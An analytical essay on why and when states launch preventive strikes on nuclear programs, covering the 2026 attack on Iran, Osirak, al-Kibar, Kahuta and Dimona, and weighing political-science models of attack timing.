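American and Iranian negotiators met three times in February, the last time in Geneva on the 26th. The next day Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, who was mediating, said that Iran had agreed to stop stockpiling enriched uranium. He told CBS that without a stockpile "there is no way you can actually create a bomb". His claim was too strong unless the agreement also covered the uranium Iran already had and let inspectors check it. Still, agreeing to stop stockpiling was a large concession if Iran meant it.

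According to press reports, Iran also offered to pause enrichment for several years and then resume it with 30 cascades of its advanced IR-6 centrifuges. American officials objected that this would exceed the limits in the 2015 agreement, and complained that Iran had turned down free reactor fuel and would not discuss its missiles. According to RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, they acknowledged that a short-term agreement might have been possible but thought it would not deal with the long-term threat. Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with Iran's negotiating.

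This disagreement was about what Iran would be allowed to do years later, so it does not explain why the attackers did not wait for the technical talks planned in Vienna in the week of 2 March. Israel had also attacked in June 2025 just before a planned round of talks. But the negotiators were meeting so often in February that almost any date would have fallen close to a meeting, so the timing does not by itself show that the attackers wanted to prevent an agreement.

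### Missiles and an expected Iranian attack

Trump also said that Iran was developing missiles that "could soon reach the American homeland". In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged that Iran had no intercontinental missiles and might have 60 by 2035 if it decided to build them. Since the mid-1990s, American intelligence agencies had been predicting that Iran would have an intercontinental missile within about ten years.

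Iran's shorter-range missiles were a danger to American bases and to Israel. On 2 March Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said that Iran was building missiles and drones as a "conventional shield" for nuclear blackmail. This resembles Ehud Barak's zone of immunity, except that the protection would come from missiles rather than a mountain, because enough of them could make any later attack too dangerous. It was a serious reason to act early, though not by any particular date. American officials put Iran's production at 100 missiles a month. Israel's 2025 forecast had implied growth of about 230 a month, so Iran was apparently rebuilding at less than half the speed Israel had feared.

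The officials who briefed reporters on 28 February gave a more urgent reason. They said that Iran might fire its missiles at American forces, either first or in response to an attack, and that striking early would save lives. Two days later Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited only the risk of retaliation. "We knew that there was going to be an Israeli action," he said, according to AFP's *Rubio says Israel's strike plan triggered US attack on Iran* (2026), adding that Iran would have responded by attacking Americans. KVNU's *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026) reports that he called the response "automatic" because Iran had already delegated the orders to its field commanders.

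Rubio may well have been right about how Iran would respond. But on his account, the danger to American forces came from an American ally's attack, which the United States could have tried to prevent. It appears to have restrained Israel in 2008, in 2012 and in April 2025. Rubio's account also doesn't explain why Israel chose that week. Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, called his country's attack pre-emptive too. Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran* (2026) examines Rubio's argument as a legal claim, which a later section discusses.

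### When the attackers hit nuclear sites

The opening Israeli strike hit a leadership compound in Tehran and killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The American military's published list of first-day targets included no nuclear sites. On 2 March Grossi said that nobody had struck a nuclear facility. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), gives the dates of the later attacks.

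| Date in 2026 | Site | What the IAEA or Iran reported |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Natanz | The IAEA saw damaged entrance buildings at the underground plant |
| 4 March | Bushehr | Iran reported the first of four attacks on the power plant's site |
| 12 and 21 March | Natanz | Iran reported further attacks; the IAEA saw damage to non-nuclear buildings |
| 27 March | Khondab | Iran reported an attack on the heavy-water plant; the IAEA later saw severe damage |

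In June 2025, by contrast, Israel bombed Natanz in its first wave of strikes. The order of targets in 2026 suggests that the attackers saw no urgent danger at the nuclear sites. It does not show that they had stopped caring about the nuclear program, because the known enrichment plants were already in ruins and the most important uranium was too deep to bomb.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Trump named a more specific nuclear target in July, after the war resumed following a short ceasefire. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on July 20 that Israeli intelligence believed Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain the previous fall. The next day Trump said that American forces would hit the site "probably pretty soon". Asked whether the centrifuges were there, he answered, "They may have, we don't have it on record" (Sutherland and Cleary, 2026, *What Is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s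 Underground Nuclear Site That Trump Is Threatening?*). He added that the site meant nothing unless Iran also had the uranium.

If the Israeli report is accurate, moving the centrifuges is the best candidate for a datable nuclear event before the war. But American and Israeli leaders did not cite it in explaining the February attack. They also did not bomb Pickaxe Mountain in the 2025 campaign or in the first five months of the new war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). They may have learned of the transfer late, or judged it less important than they later claimed. The site's depth only partly explains why they did not bomb it. Albright said that bombs could not get through the mountain but could still shut down the complex by hitting its tunnel entrances, ventilation and power supply.

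### Regime change

Trump ended his speech on 28 February by calling on Iranians to "take over your government", according to PBS News' *Read Trump's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026). Mona Yacoubian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought this made the war look more like an attempt at regime change. Killing Khamenei at the start also fits regime change better than an attempt to stop a bomb, since the evidence did not show that he had ordered one.

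Iran had recently put down large protests, so Trump could have thought the government was vulnerable. He had threatened to intervene if it killed protesters, but held back at the height of the crackdown, when an attack might have helped the protesters most. This suggests the protests alone did not determine when he attacked. On 1 December he said he was not seeking a change of leadership in Iran but would not object to one.

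### The program at the end of 2026

Heavy fighting wound down in April. In June the United States carried out new strikes after Trump warned that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026). An interim ceasefire followed, but the war resumed on 7 July, largely as a fight over the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

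Nobody is known to have found Iran enriching uranium since the 2025 strikes, and as of October even Israel did not allege it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *The status of Iran’s nuclear programme* lists Iran's main plants for making uranium gas and uranium metal as destroyed. It says the strikes probably destroyed many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges that were running at Natanz and Fordow. Nearly 4,000 more were idle at the time and may be salvageable. Enriching 60 percent uranium to weapons grade would require relatively few centrifuges.

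The IAEA still has not accounted for the uranium. Grossi said in March that a little more than 200 kilograms of the 60 percent material was probably still at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are there and perhaps 80 are at Fordow, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Even Grossi's figure is enough for nearly five bombs by the IAEA's measure. The uranium is stored as gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American intelligence agencies reportedly think that Iranians can still reach it through a narrow opening. The agencies are also reportedly confident that they would notice an attempt to remove it.

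Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in June and again in the autumn, but no other nuclear site. In September the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. On 13 November the agency reported that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances". Before June 2025 inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily. Without regular inspections, any new claim that Iran has crossed a threshold will rest mostly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check.

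Diplomacy also stalled. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reports that on 8 November Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in quiet talks. By 1 December he said that he no longer needed an agreement because the American naval blockade was working. Three days later he said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Netanyahu, now a caretaker prime minister, had reportedly come close to ordering such strikes but failed to get American support, which his office denied. Trump's timing therefore depended on coalition talks in Jerusalem rather than on Iran's uranium work.

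### Trigger, deadline and opportunity

Rubio said the United States attacked when it did because it had learned that Israel was about to attack. The disappointing talks in Geneva two days earlier probably mattered too, since officials gave them as a reason. But a campaign of this size takes weeks to prepare, so the talks could at most have persuaded Trump to use an existing plan. It is less clear why Israel decided to attack.

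The only deadline with a date was Israel's planned attack, after which Washington expected heavier American casualties. Israel set that deadline, and Washington might have been able to postpone it. Iran's growing missile force made waiting more dangerous but did not require an attack in any particular month. The start of enrichment inside Pickaxe Mountain could have been a real nuclear deadline, but no official said in February that enrichment there was about to begin.

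The opportunity was Iran's weakness after the 2025 war. Iran had fired about 500 missiles at Israel, and Israeli aircraft had hit its launchers, depots and factories. Iran was rebuilding, so an attack in February faced a smaller arsenal than one later in the year probably would have. The attackers may have chosen the day itself because of Khamenei's location. Hegseth said the strike on him used American intelligence, and if that intelligence showed where he would be that Saturday morning, the attackers might not have had the same chance on Sunday.

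## What set the dates: program progress, discovery or opportunity

A government might attack a nuclear program because the program has advanced, because the government has just discovered earlier progress, or because a temporary weakness on the other side makes an attack easier. The table compares the main cases. Where no attack followed, the trigger is the event that led officials to plan or threaten one.

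| Case | Trigger | Deadline | Opportunity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Expectation of a Chinese bomb | First test | None; Moscow refused to help | No attack |
| Osirak, 1981 | French fuel deliveries and warnings of an Iraqi weapon | Reactor start-up, expected from July | New F-16s and Iraq's war with Iran, neither specific to June | Israel bombed the reactor |
| North Korea, 1994 | Unloading of the fuel rods | Reprocessing of the rods | None apparent | Agreement to freeze the program |
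| Al-Kibar, 2007 | Photographs obtained in March | Reactor start-up, possible at any time after early August | Undefended site, as long as the secret held | Israel bombed the reactor |
| Iran, 2011–12 | Enrichment moving into the mountain at Fordow | Barak's "zone of immunity" | Possibly the American election | No attack; sanctions, then talks |
| Iran, June 2025 (Israel) | Israeli military successes in autumn 2024 | Repair of Iran's air defenses | Weak air defenses and a crippled Hezbollah | Israel attacked |
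| Iran, June 2025 (United States) | Israel's early success | None in the nuclear program | Open airspace over Iran | United States bombed three sites |
| Iran, February 2026 | Israel's planned attack, by Rubio's account | The same Israeli attack | Depleted Iranian missile force | War |

A milestone in a nuclear program was neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. Milestones set the deadline for only two of the attacks that took place, those on Osirak and al-Kibar. The later attacks on Iran had either a military deadline or none. The United States did not attack to prevent China's first test, nor did it attack when North Korea unloaded its fuel rods in 1994 or reprocessed them in 2003, after the agreement in the table had collapsed.

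The opportunity column should be read with some suspicion, because anyone who looks for a temporary weakness around the date of an attack will probably find one, and few people look for weaknesses that nobody used. For the 2025 attack on Iran, there is evidence from before the event. Eisenstadt (2025), in *Attacking Iran's Nuclear Program*, wrote that March that many Israelis saw Iran's weakness as a "unique opportunity". Iran's progress still mattered. According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Iran risked provoking the attack it hoped to avoid if it used its nuclear capability as a threat.

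### Waiting until a bomb seems near

Political scientists Bas and Coe (2016) give the most detailed theory of timing in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*. In their mathematical model, one state is trying to build nuclear weapons while another watches and can attack. The program has two stages. In each period, a first-stage program has some chance of reaching the second stage, and a second-stage program has some chance of producing a bomb. The watcher only occasionally learns which stage the program has reached. War would hurt the watcher, so it puts off attacking while a bomb seems unlikely. Once the bomb exists, attacking is no longer worthwhile, and the watcher has to make larger concessions.

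A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the decision works. Suppose that a rival's bomb would be a loss of 100 to the watcher, and that a program in its last stage has a 20 percent chance of success per period. Waiting one more period gains the watcher 5, because it postpones the harm of war and leaves time for good news. If the watcher believes with probability *b* that the program is in its last stage, the expected loss from waiting is *b* × 0.20 × 100, or 20*b*. Attacking is better than waiting when 20*b* is more than 5, so when *b* is above 25 percent.

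At a belief of 10 percent, the loss from waiting is 2 and the gain is 5, so the watcher waits. Then a spy brings documents that raise the belief to 60 percent. The loss from waiting rises to 12, and the watcher attacks, although the program has not advanced. Al-Kibar was similar. The Syrians had been building for about six years when the Mossad copied the photographs, and within days Olmert decided to attack.

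A lack of news can also lead to war. Bas and Coe give a formula in their appendix for how a watcher's suspicion grows when it learns nothing. If the program in the example has a 10 percent chance per period of moving from the first stage to the last, a watcher that was once sure it was in the first stage should put the chance of the last stage at 8 percent after one period without news, 19 percent after three and 26 percent after five. The watcher would then attack, even though the program was almost three times as likely to still be in its first stage. Bas and Coe call this a "mistaken" war.

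In this example, suspicion never rises above 44 percent, no matter how long the silence lasts, because a program that had reached the last stage long ago would probably have produced a bomb by now. A watcher that needed to be 50 percent sure would never attack because of silence alone.

The attackers' behavior in the next war with Iran after June 2025 fits poorly with the explanation that they struck because they were losing information about its nuclear program. Inspectors had been unable to visit the bombed sites for eight months before that war, which could suggest such a motive. But one of Trump's officials said the short-term threat came from missiles, and the published American targets for the first day included no nuclear sites.

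Intelligence that a program is further from a bomb than expected gives its opponents reason to wait. According to Bas and Coe, sources suggest that the United States and Israel thought from 2003 to early 2005 that Iran was within four years of a bomb, but new developments in 2005 apparently led Washington to push its estimate to 2010 or later. Better monitoring therefore reduces the risk of a mistaken war, but it can also give a program more time to succeed, which is why Bas and Coe warn that it might encourage proliferation.

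The model treats the cost of war as fixed, but Bas and Coe also show that if this cost is low enough, the watcher attacks sooner. Suppose weak air defenses make the cost of an attack much lower this month than it will be later, so that waiting gains only 1 instead of 5. The threshold in the example falls from 25 percent to 5 percent, and a watcher with the same 10 percent belief now attacks. This is close to what Israeli officials said privately about 2025. They had new intelligence on weapons research, but most of the change was in the cost of an attack.

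The model explains the attacks on the two reactors less well. Its only deadline is the completion of a bomb, but Begin and Olmert feared that they would lose the ability to attack years earlier. Adding an earlier step after which an attack becomes unacceptable could fix this. A rational watcher would then attack before that step, even if the bomb was still far off. The revised model fits Osirak but predicts less, because the date of an attack then depends on what a particular government finds unacceptable.

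### Attacking on suspicion

Bas and Coe assume that the watching state knows the program exists. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, consider cases where it may not. They argue that if everyone could see a state starting to build a bomb, the threat of a preventive war would deter it from starting, and there would be peace. If a state can hide its effort, it may be tempted to finish the bomb in secret and present it as an accomplished fact. Its enemies know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

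In a reply on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, one writer identifies the article's key innovation as a time lag. A state's investment in weapons does not make it stronger at once, and the delay gives its enemy a chance to attack. The writer lists three conditions that matter: the cost of war, its effectiveness and the enemy's uncertainty about the program. The writer also disputes parts of the article's account of the 2003 Iraq War.

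Iraq in 2003 is the obvious example of a war over a program that turned out not to exist. Israel's fear in 2025 that it might miss a secret Iranian decision follows the same logic. Al-Kibar fits less well, because the program was hidden and Israel suspected it for three years without attacking. Bush refused to attack even after his analysts had confirmed the reactor, partly because of the mistake in Iraq. Neither theory accounts for how one mistaken war can raise the standard of evidence for the next.

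### Hostility, autocracy and opposed interests

The best-known statistical study focuses more on which programs attract attacks than on when the attacks happen. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons, or seriously considered doing so. They found three conditions that made this more likely: earlier violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the program, and opposed foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation did not seem to influence them.

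There have been few attacks by any count. Fuhrmann's later survey, which runs past 2000, lists more than a dozen, but most took place during wars that had other causes. For example, Iraq bombed Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iranian economic and industrial targets. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps count only two peacetime strikes since 1941, on Osirak and al-Kibar. They evidently exclude American missile strikes on Iraqi nuclear sites in 1993 and 1998, which took place outside a full-scale war.

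Algeria shows that hostility between two countries affects whether one attacks the other's nuclear program. Fuhrmann writes that Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and was among the last countries to consider normal relations with Israel. But Israel never raided its nuclear plants, partly because the two countries had not fought a major war.

Fuhrmann and Kreps applied the same reasoning to Iran in January 2012. They wrote that an autocratic Iran was the kind of country others would talk about bombing, but that an actual attack was less likely than the media implied, because states rarely attacked without a history of violent conflict and Israel and Iran had never fought directly. No attack came until June 2025, after Iran and Israel had exchanged direct attacks in 2024. This supports their theory, but the 2024 fighting also wrecked Iran's air defenses. Hostility and opportunity increased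 together, so the case can't show which mattered more.

None of the three conditions can explain the date of an attack. Iraq was an autocracy hostile to Israel both in 1976, when it signed the reactor contract, and in 1981, when Israel bombed the reactor.

### The dispute over proximity

Bas and Coe find that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most of what happens between a state seeking the bomb and its potential attackers. They say their evidence contradicts earlier studies. According to Chicago Policy Review's summary, *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the likelihood of an attack in peacetime was about 6 percent when estimates put success less than four years away, and 1.9 percent when they put it further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely in the first situation as in the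 second.

How close a program seemed to a bomb is strongly related to whether governments discussed attacking it, and more weakly related to whether they carried out an attack. An attack was about three times as likely when a bomb seemed near, but no attack occurred in 94 percent of those cases. There were so few peacetime attacks that reclassifying one or two could change the ratio a good deal.

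Osirak and al-Kibar are good candidates for reclassification. Bas and Coe count both programs as far from success, because neither Iraq nor Syria had finished the reactor it needed to make plutonium, and they assume that no potential attacker thought otherwise. On that coding, the only two peacetime strikes on Fuhrmann and Kreps's list count against the theory that states wait until a bomb is near. But Israel's cabinet debated Osirak after an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making small weapons within a year. Coding the case by what Israel apparently believed would make Osirak evidence for the theory.

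The problem is general, because most of the estimates in the data are American, while the attackers were often Israeli. Bas and Coe reply that allies often share intelligence, and they include some non-American judgments, such as an Israeli estimate in 1979 that Pakistan was close to success. They also added the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the 2007 raid on Syria to Fuhrmann and Kreps's list of attacks, and removed the 1993 and 1998 strikes on Iraq, which they considered punishment for breaking the terms that ended the Gulf War. They report that their main results hold without these changes.

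The two studies' findings conflict less than the abstracts suggest. Hostility and autocracy better predict which programs other states will consider bombing, while a bomb that seems near better explains when they begin to consider it. Neither explains much about the month in which an attack occurs.

Some of the near-success cases ended in agreements. In a later paper, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is most likely either early, when a program is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but it is backed by the threat of immediate attack instead of sanctions. The 1994 agreement with North Korea fits the late case well, because it was generous and came after the United States had prepared a plan to bomb Yongbyon.

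### India and Kahuta

Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta is a hard test for all these theories, because India did not attack it even though nearly all their conditions for an attack were present by 1984.

India discovered Pakistan's program late. Joshi's *Hubris, Biases, and Overlearning* (2022) finds that Indian intelligence in the mid-1970s missed the engineer A. Q. Khan's secret effort to acquire enrichment technology. By 1981 the Indian Air Force was studying whether it could destroy the plant at Kahuta, according to Brookings' *In 1981 Indian Air Force conducted feasibility study on attacking Kahuta*. The Express Tribune's *Indira Gandhi considered military strike on Pakistan's nuclear sites* (2015) describes a CIA paper from that September, which said that the prime minister was considering an attack as the United States was about to supply Pakistan with F-16 fighters. The new aircraft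 would have made a later raid harder. Israel faced the same kind of deadline in 2025, when it expected Iran to rebuild its air defenses.

Dawn's *Israel planned to hit Kahuta from India's Jamnagar base* retells a book's account of what happened next. In February 1983 Indian officers went secretly to Israel to buy electronic equipment for defeating Kahuta's air defenses. That autumn the head of Pakistan's atomic energy commission warned an Indian counterpart in Vienna that Pakistan would answer a raid on Kahuta by attacking Trombay, India's nuclear research center near Bombay. India suspended its plan, and Israel offered to carry out the raid from Indian bases.

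Accounts disagree about how close India and Israel came to striking Pakistan's nuclear site. Business Today's *Ex-CIA officer confirms Indira Gandhi blocked India-Israel strike on Pak nuke site* (2025) reports that Gandhi first cleared the joint plan and then withdrew. That account relies partly on testimony a former CIA officer gave four decades later. Asianet Newsable points out that the declassified CIA files do not confirm that a raid ever had full political clearance.

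Neither ignorance nor military weakness can explain why India held back. By 1983 the US State Department had "unambiguous evidence" of Pakistan's weapons program, according to the National Security Archive, and India had been planning for an attack on Kahuta for two years. In an assessment from about November 1984, the CIA judged India capable of a preemptive airstrike, according to Swarajya's *India Could've Destroyed Pakistan's Nuclear Plants With Its Superior Air Power* (2017).

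The most likely explanation is the damage that retaliation could cause. Trombay had reactors near one of the world's largest cities, while Kahuta had none. A Lawrence Livermore Laboratory study of a similar danger in Pakistan found that an Indian attack on Karachi's power reactor could release enough iodine-131 to cause "heavy casualties" from thyroid cancer, according to the National Security Archive (2025).

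The Kahuta case supports part of each theory. Pakistan was an old enemy under military rule and seemed close to a bomb, and India seriously considered an attack, as both pairs of scholars would predict. Bas and Coe can explain India's restraint by the high cost of war. Fuhrmann and Kreps have more difficulty explaining it, because the Pakistani threat appears to have stopped a plan and Indian officials also feared condemnation. But their finding is an average over many cases, and few other potential attackers had such a vulnerable target of their own near a major city.

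The F-16s turned out not to be a final deadline. Rajiv Gandhi considered attacking Kahuta again in 1986–87, after Pakistan had received the aircraft.

### Egypt and Dimona

According to Fuhrmann, Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor, possibly with Soviet help, during the crisis that led to the June 1967 war. The reactor had already been running for several years, so Egypt evidently did not treat start-up as a deadline for attacking.

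In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) use the case to illustrate an earlier model, in which a state may go to war to stop an enemy from getting a powerful new weapon. Egypt knew about Israel's program long before it succeeded, but had only rudimentary ways to follow its progress. Their model implies that fear of an Israeli bomb should have helped cause the war. They acknowledge that the historical work making this claim is controversial.

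President Truman, by contrast, let the Soviet Union finish the bomb it was working on in the late 1940s. In the same article, Bas and Coe attribute this partly to a mistaken American belief that the Soviets would need much longer. American expectations mattered more than the actual state of the Soviet program, as they did again with China in 1964.

The Dimona case is weak evidence for any theory of timing. A crisis over troops in the Sinai and Israeli shipping had brought Egypt and Israel close to war, and once a general war seems likely, attacking a reactor as well adds little risk. The crisis would therefore have been an opportunity to bomb Dimona, whatever had caused it. Israel then attacked first and destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground, so nobody can know whether Egypt would have carried out its plan to bomb the reactor.

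Fuhrmann and Kreps's conditions only partly fit the Dimona case. Egypt and Israel had fought before and had opposed interests, but Israel was a democracy. All the completed strikes on states without nuclear weapons were against undemocratic states, but Dimona suggests that this is partly due to which plans happened to go ahead.

### A small and skewed record

Fuhrmann and Kreps identify two peacetime strikes, and the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 bring the total to four. Israel took part in all four, the first two alone and the last two with the United States. Any pattern in their timing may therefore reflect Israeli history and politics more than a general rule about how states behave.

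Attacks that governments considered and rejected provide a larger sample, but historians learn about them only when governments release files or officials talk. Bas and Coe had to assume that the United States seriously considered attacking Libya in 2003, and that it or Israel considered attacking Iran in 2003 and 2005, because the documents were still secret. Plans that never leaked are missing. Debs and Monteiro's argument implies that the most effective threats are missing too, because a government that is deterred from starting a program leaves no program to study and no attack whose timing can be examined.

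The intelligence data are also biased, because American agencies paid less attention to the programs of friendly states, as Bas and Coe note from earlier research. Detailed estimates are therefore more likely to exist for hostile countries, which makes it harder to separate the effect of hostility from that of a program's progress.

The cases also influenced one another. Olmert acted under the Begin Doctrine, and Iran dispersed and buried its plants at least partly because it had seen what happened to a program with a single vulnerable reactor. Israel's 2026 campaign exploited damage from its 2025 campaign. Four attacks linked in this way provide less evidence than four unrelated ones would.

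## Whether the last chances were real

Begin said that June 1981 was Israel's last opportunity to destroy Osirak. He was talking about that one reactor, but listeners could easily have thought he meant the last chance to keep Iraq from getting a bomb. Ten years later, Iraq was still trying to build a bomb, and foreign inspectors were dismantling its program.

### Four meanings of "point of no return"

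An official who warns of a point of no return may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that technical problems can no longer stop the program, that weapons will no longer be able to reach it, that the consequences of an attack are becoming too severe, or that an attack will soon be politically impossible.

| Claim | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Technical problems can no longer stop the program | Its engineers have already carried out every difficult step successfully |
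| Weapons can no longer reach it | The sites are deeper than the attacker's bombs can penetrate, or nobody outside knows where they are |
| An attack has become too costly | Casualty estimates or war plans show a sharp rise in the expected harm after a certain step |
| Politics will no longer permit an attack | An ally refuses consent, a cabinet votes no, or a likely successor is known to oppose an attack |

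Speakers often support one claim with evidence for another. In 2005 the Israeli chief of staff said Iran would soon know how to build a bomb, but that did not show whether aircraft could still destroy its plants. Even if an attack will be impossible next year, it may not work this year either.

### How much plutonium Osirak could have made

*Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) collects estimates of how much plutonium Iraq could have made in the reactor if nobody had stopped it. The last column of the table shows how long Iraq would have needed to make 8 kilograms, the amount the IAEA calls a "significant quantity".

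| Whose estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraq, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket of uranium around the core | 10 kg | About 10 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | About 4 months |

The Congressional Research Service thought in 1981 that 10 to 30 years was most likely for a single warhead.

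Cheating on this scale would have been hard to hide. Reiter writes that making enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians were to stay at the reactor until 1989, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit every two to four weeks. Making plutonium would also have used more fuel than research, so France would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries. The CIA strongly believed that Iraq would struggle to build a uranium blanket without the French or the IAEA detecting it.

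Inspections might not have worked. Iraq had already used the war with Iran as a reason to keep inspectors out, and in January 1981 it imposed a blackout, which would have made cameras useless. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote with David Albright in 1998 that the Iraqis had expected to remove uranium between inspections. But Hamza said in 2003 that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor", and Albright came to think that Hamza exaggerated his experiences. The case for inspection depends mainly on France being willing to cut off the fuel, which is likely but unproven, and not on Hamza's testimony.

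### Iraq's secret program

Begin was right that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons. In private meetings from 1978 to 1981, Saddam repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed them to confront Israel, according to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. But his officials had done little to organize a weapons program. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, found that the effort was in "drift" before the raid, and that the raid "triggered a covert nuclear weapons program that did not previously exist". Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for the experience it would need if it later acquired a better reactor that inspectors did not monitor.

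Saddam had imprisoned Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, but in September 1981 he brought him back and told him that Iraq needed "something to deter them with". According to Reiter, the program had 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and afterward grew to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Some of that growth might have happened anyway, given Saddam's ambitions. The claim that no weapons program existed before the raid also depends partly on Iraqi scientists, who had reason to describe their work as a response to an Israeli attack. Reiter thinks one of them, Imad Khadduri, probably overstated the case when he said the program began only after the raid. There is much stronger evidence that the program became larger and more secret. American officials saw this risk as early as August 1981, when a State Department intelligence assessment, quoted in The Independent's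 *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021), said the raid had set Iraq back "temporarily" but might have heightened its interest in getting a weapon.

After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, which was easy to find, Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he said. Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked on enrichment elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise the new plants. Almost nobody could find them, and American bombers missed many of them in 1991.

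The extra money bought less progress than one might expect from the figures. Braut-Hegghammer writes in War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* that in 1985 the scientists promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990, without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline. The program began to make progress only after Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took it over and bought equipment from Germany and other countries.

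### Whether the raid bought time until 1991

Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. As American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia, Israeli leaders credited this to Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*. Tamsett makes the most careful version of their argument, holding that the loss of Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which was too difficult to finish in time. France did refuse to rebuild the reactor, and Iraq started planning a secret one in 1985 but had essentially abandoned it by 1988. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was the harder route.

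Reiter replies that by 1991 the Iraqis had still not worked out how to make the explosive lenses or the neutron initiator, both of which a plutonium bomb would also have needed. If he is right, Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 with or without the raid. But this limits the harm he can blame on the raid, since the larger program had not produced a weapon by then either.

Iraq was still some years from a bomb. In August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and planned to have 1,000. Jafar expected these to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for a single weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* says Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Braut-Hegghammer wrote in 2011 that Iraq "stood on the threshold" of a nuclear capability. Her later, more cautious account says that Kamil told Saddam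 much the same in the fall of 1990, and that this was not true.

The events of 1990 provide a better argument for the raid than Tamsett's. After invading Kuwait, Iraq secretly began a crash program to make a bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were monitoring. This became known only after Kamil defected in 1995, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*. In April 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq had about 12.6 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh fuel, half of a significant quantity, and another 35.6 kilograms in irradiated fuel, which was harder to use. If Osirak had been running since 1981, Iraq might have had more fuel to seize, although France was planning to switch to a type unusable in bombs. Inspections deter governments that fear being caught,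 and by late 1990 Saddam had less reason to worry about that.

After Osirak started up, Iraq's weapons program could still have failed for technical reasons, and the same aircraft could still have hit the reactor in August. The claim that waiting would make an attack more harmful was partly true, because fallout would have become a serious danger after months of operation, though not in the first days. No one can test the political claim that Peres would never have ordered an attack, because Begin won the election, possibly with some help from the raid. June 1981 was therefore close to the last chance to bomb the reactor without an argument about fallout, though chances to prevent an Iraqi bomb would have remained long afterward.

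### Why Syria did not rebuild

The technical claim also fails for al-Kibar, because Syria had no known reprocessing plant and would have needed one to extract plutonium from the fuel.

The missing reprocessing plant did give Israel a reason not to wait for a later target. Such a plant is much harder to find than a reactor, and Israel had needed years to identify even the reactor. Al-Kibar may have been the last part of the program that Israel could be confident of finding. Aircraft could still have reached it after start-up, but an attack would have become more dangerous as radioactive material built up in the core. The political claim is doubtful because Olmert's rival Barak also favored an attack, but at a later date.

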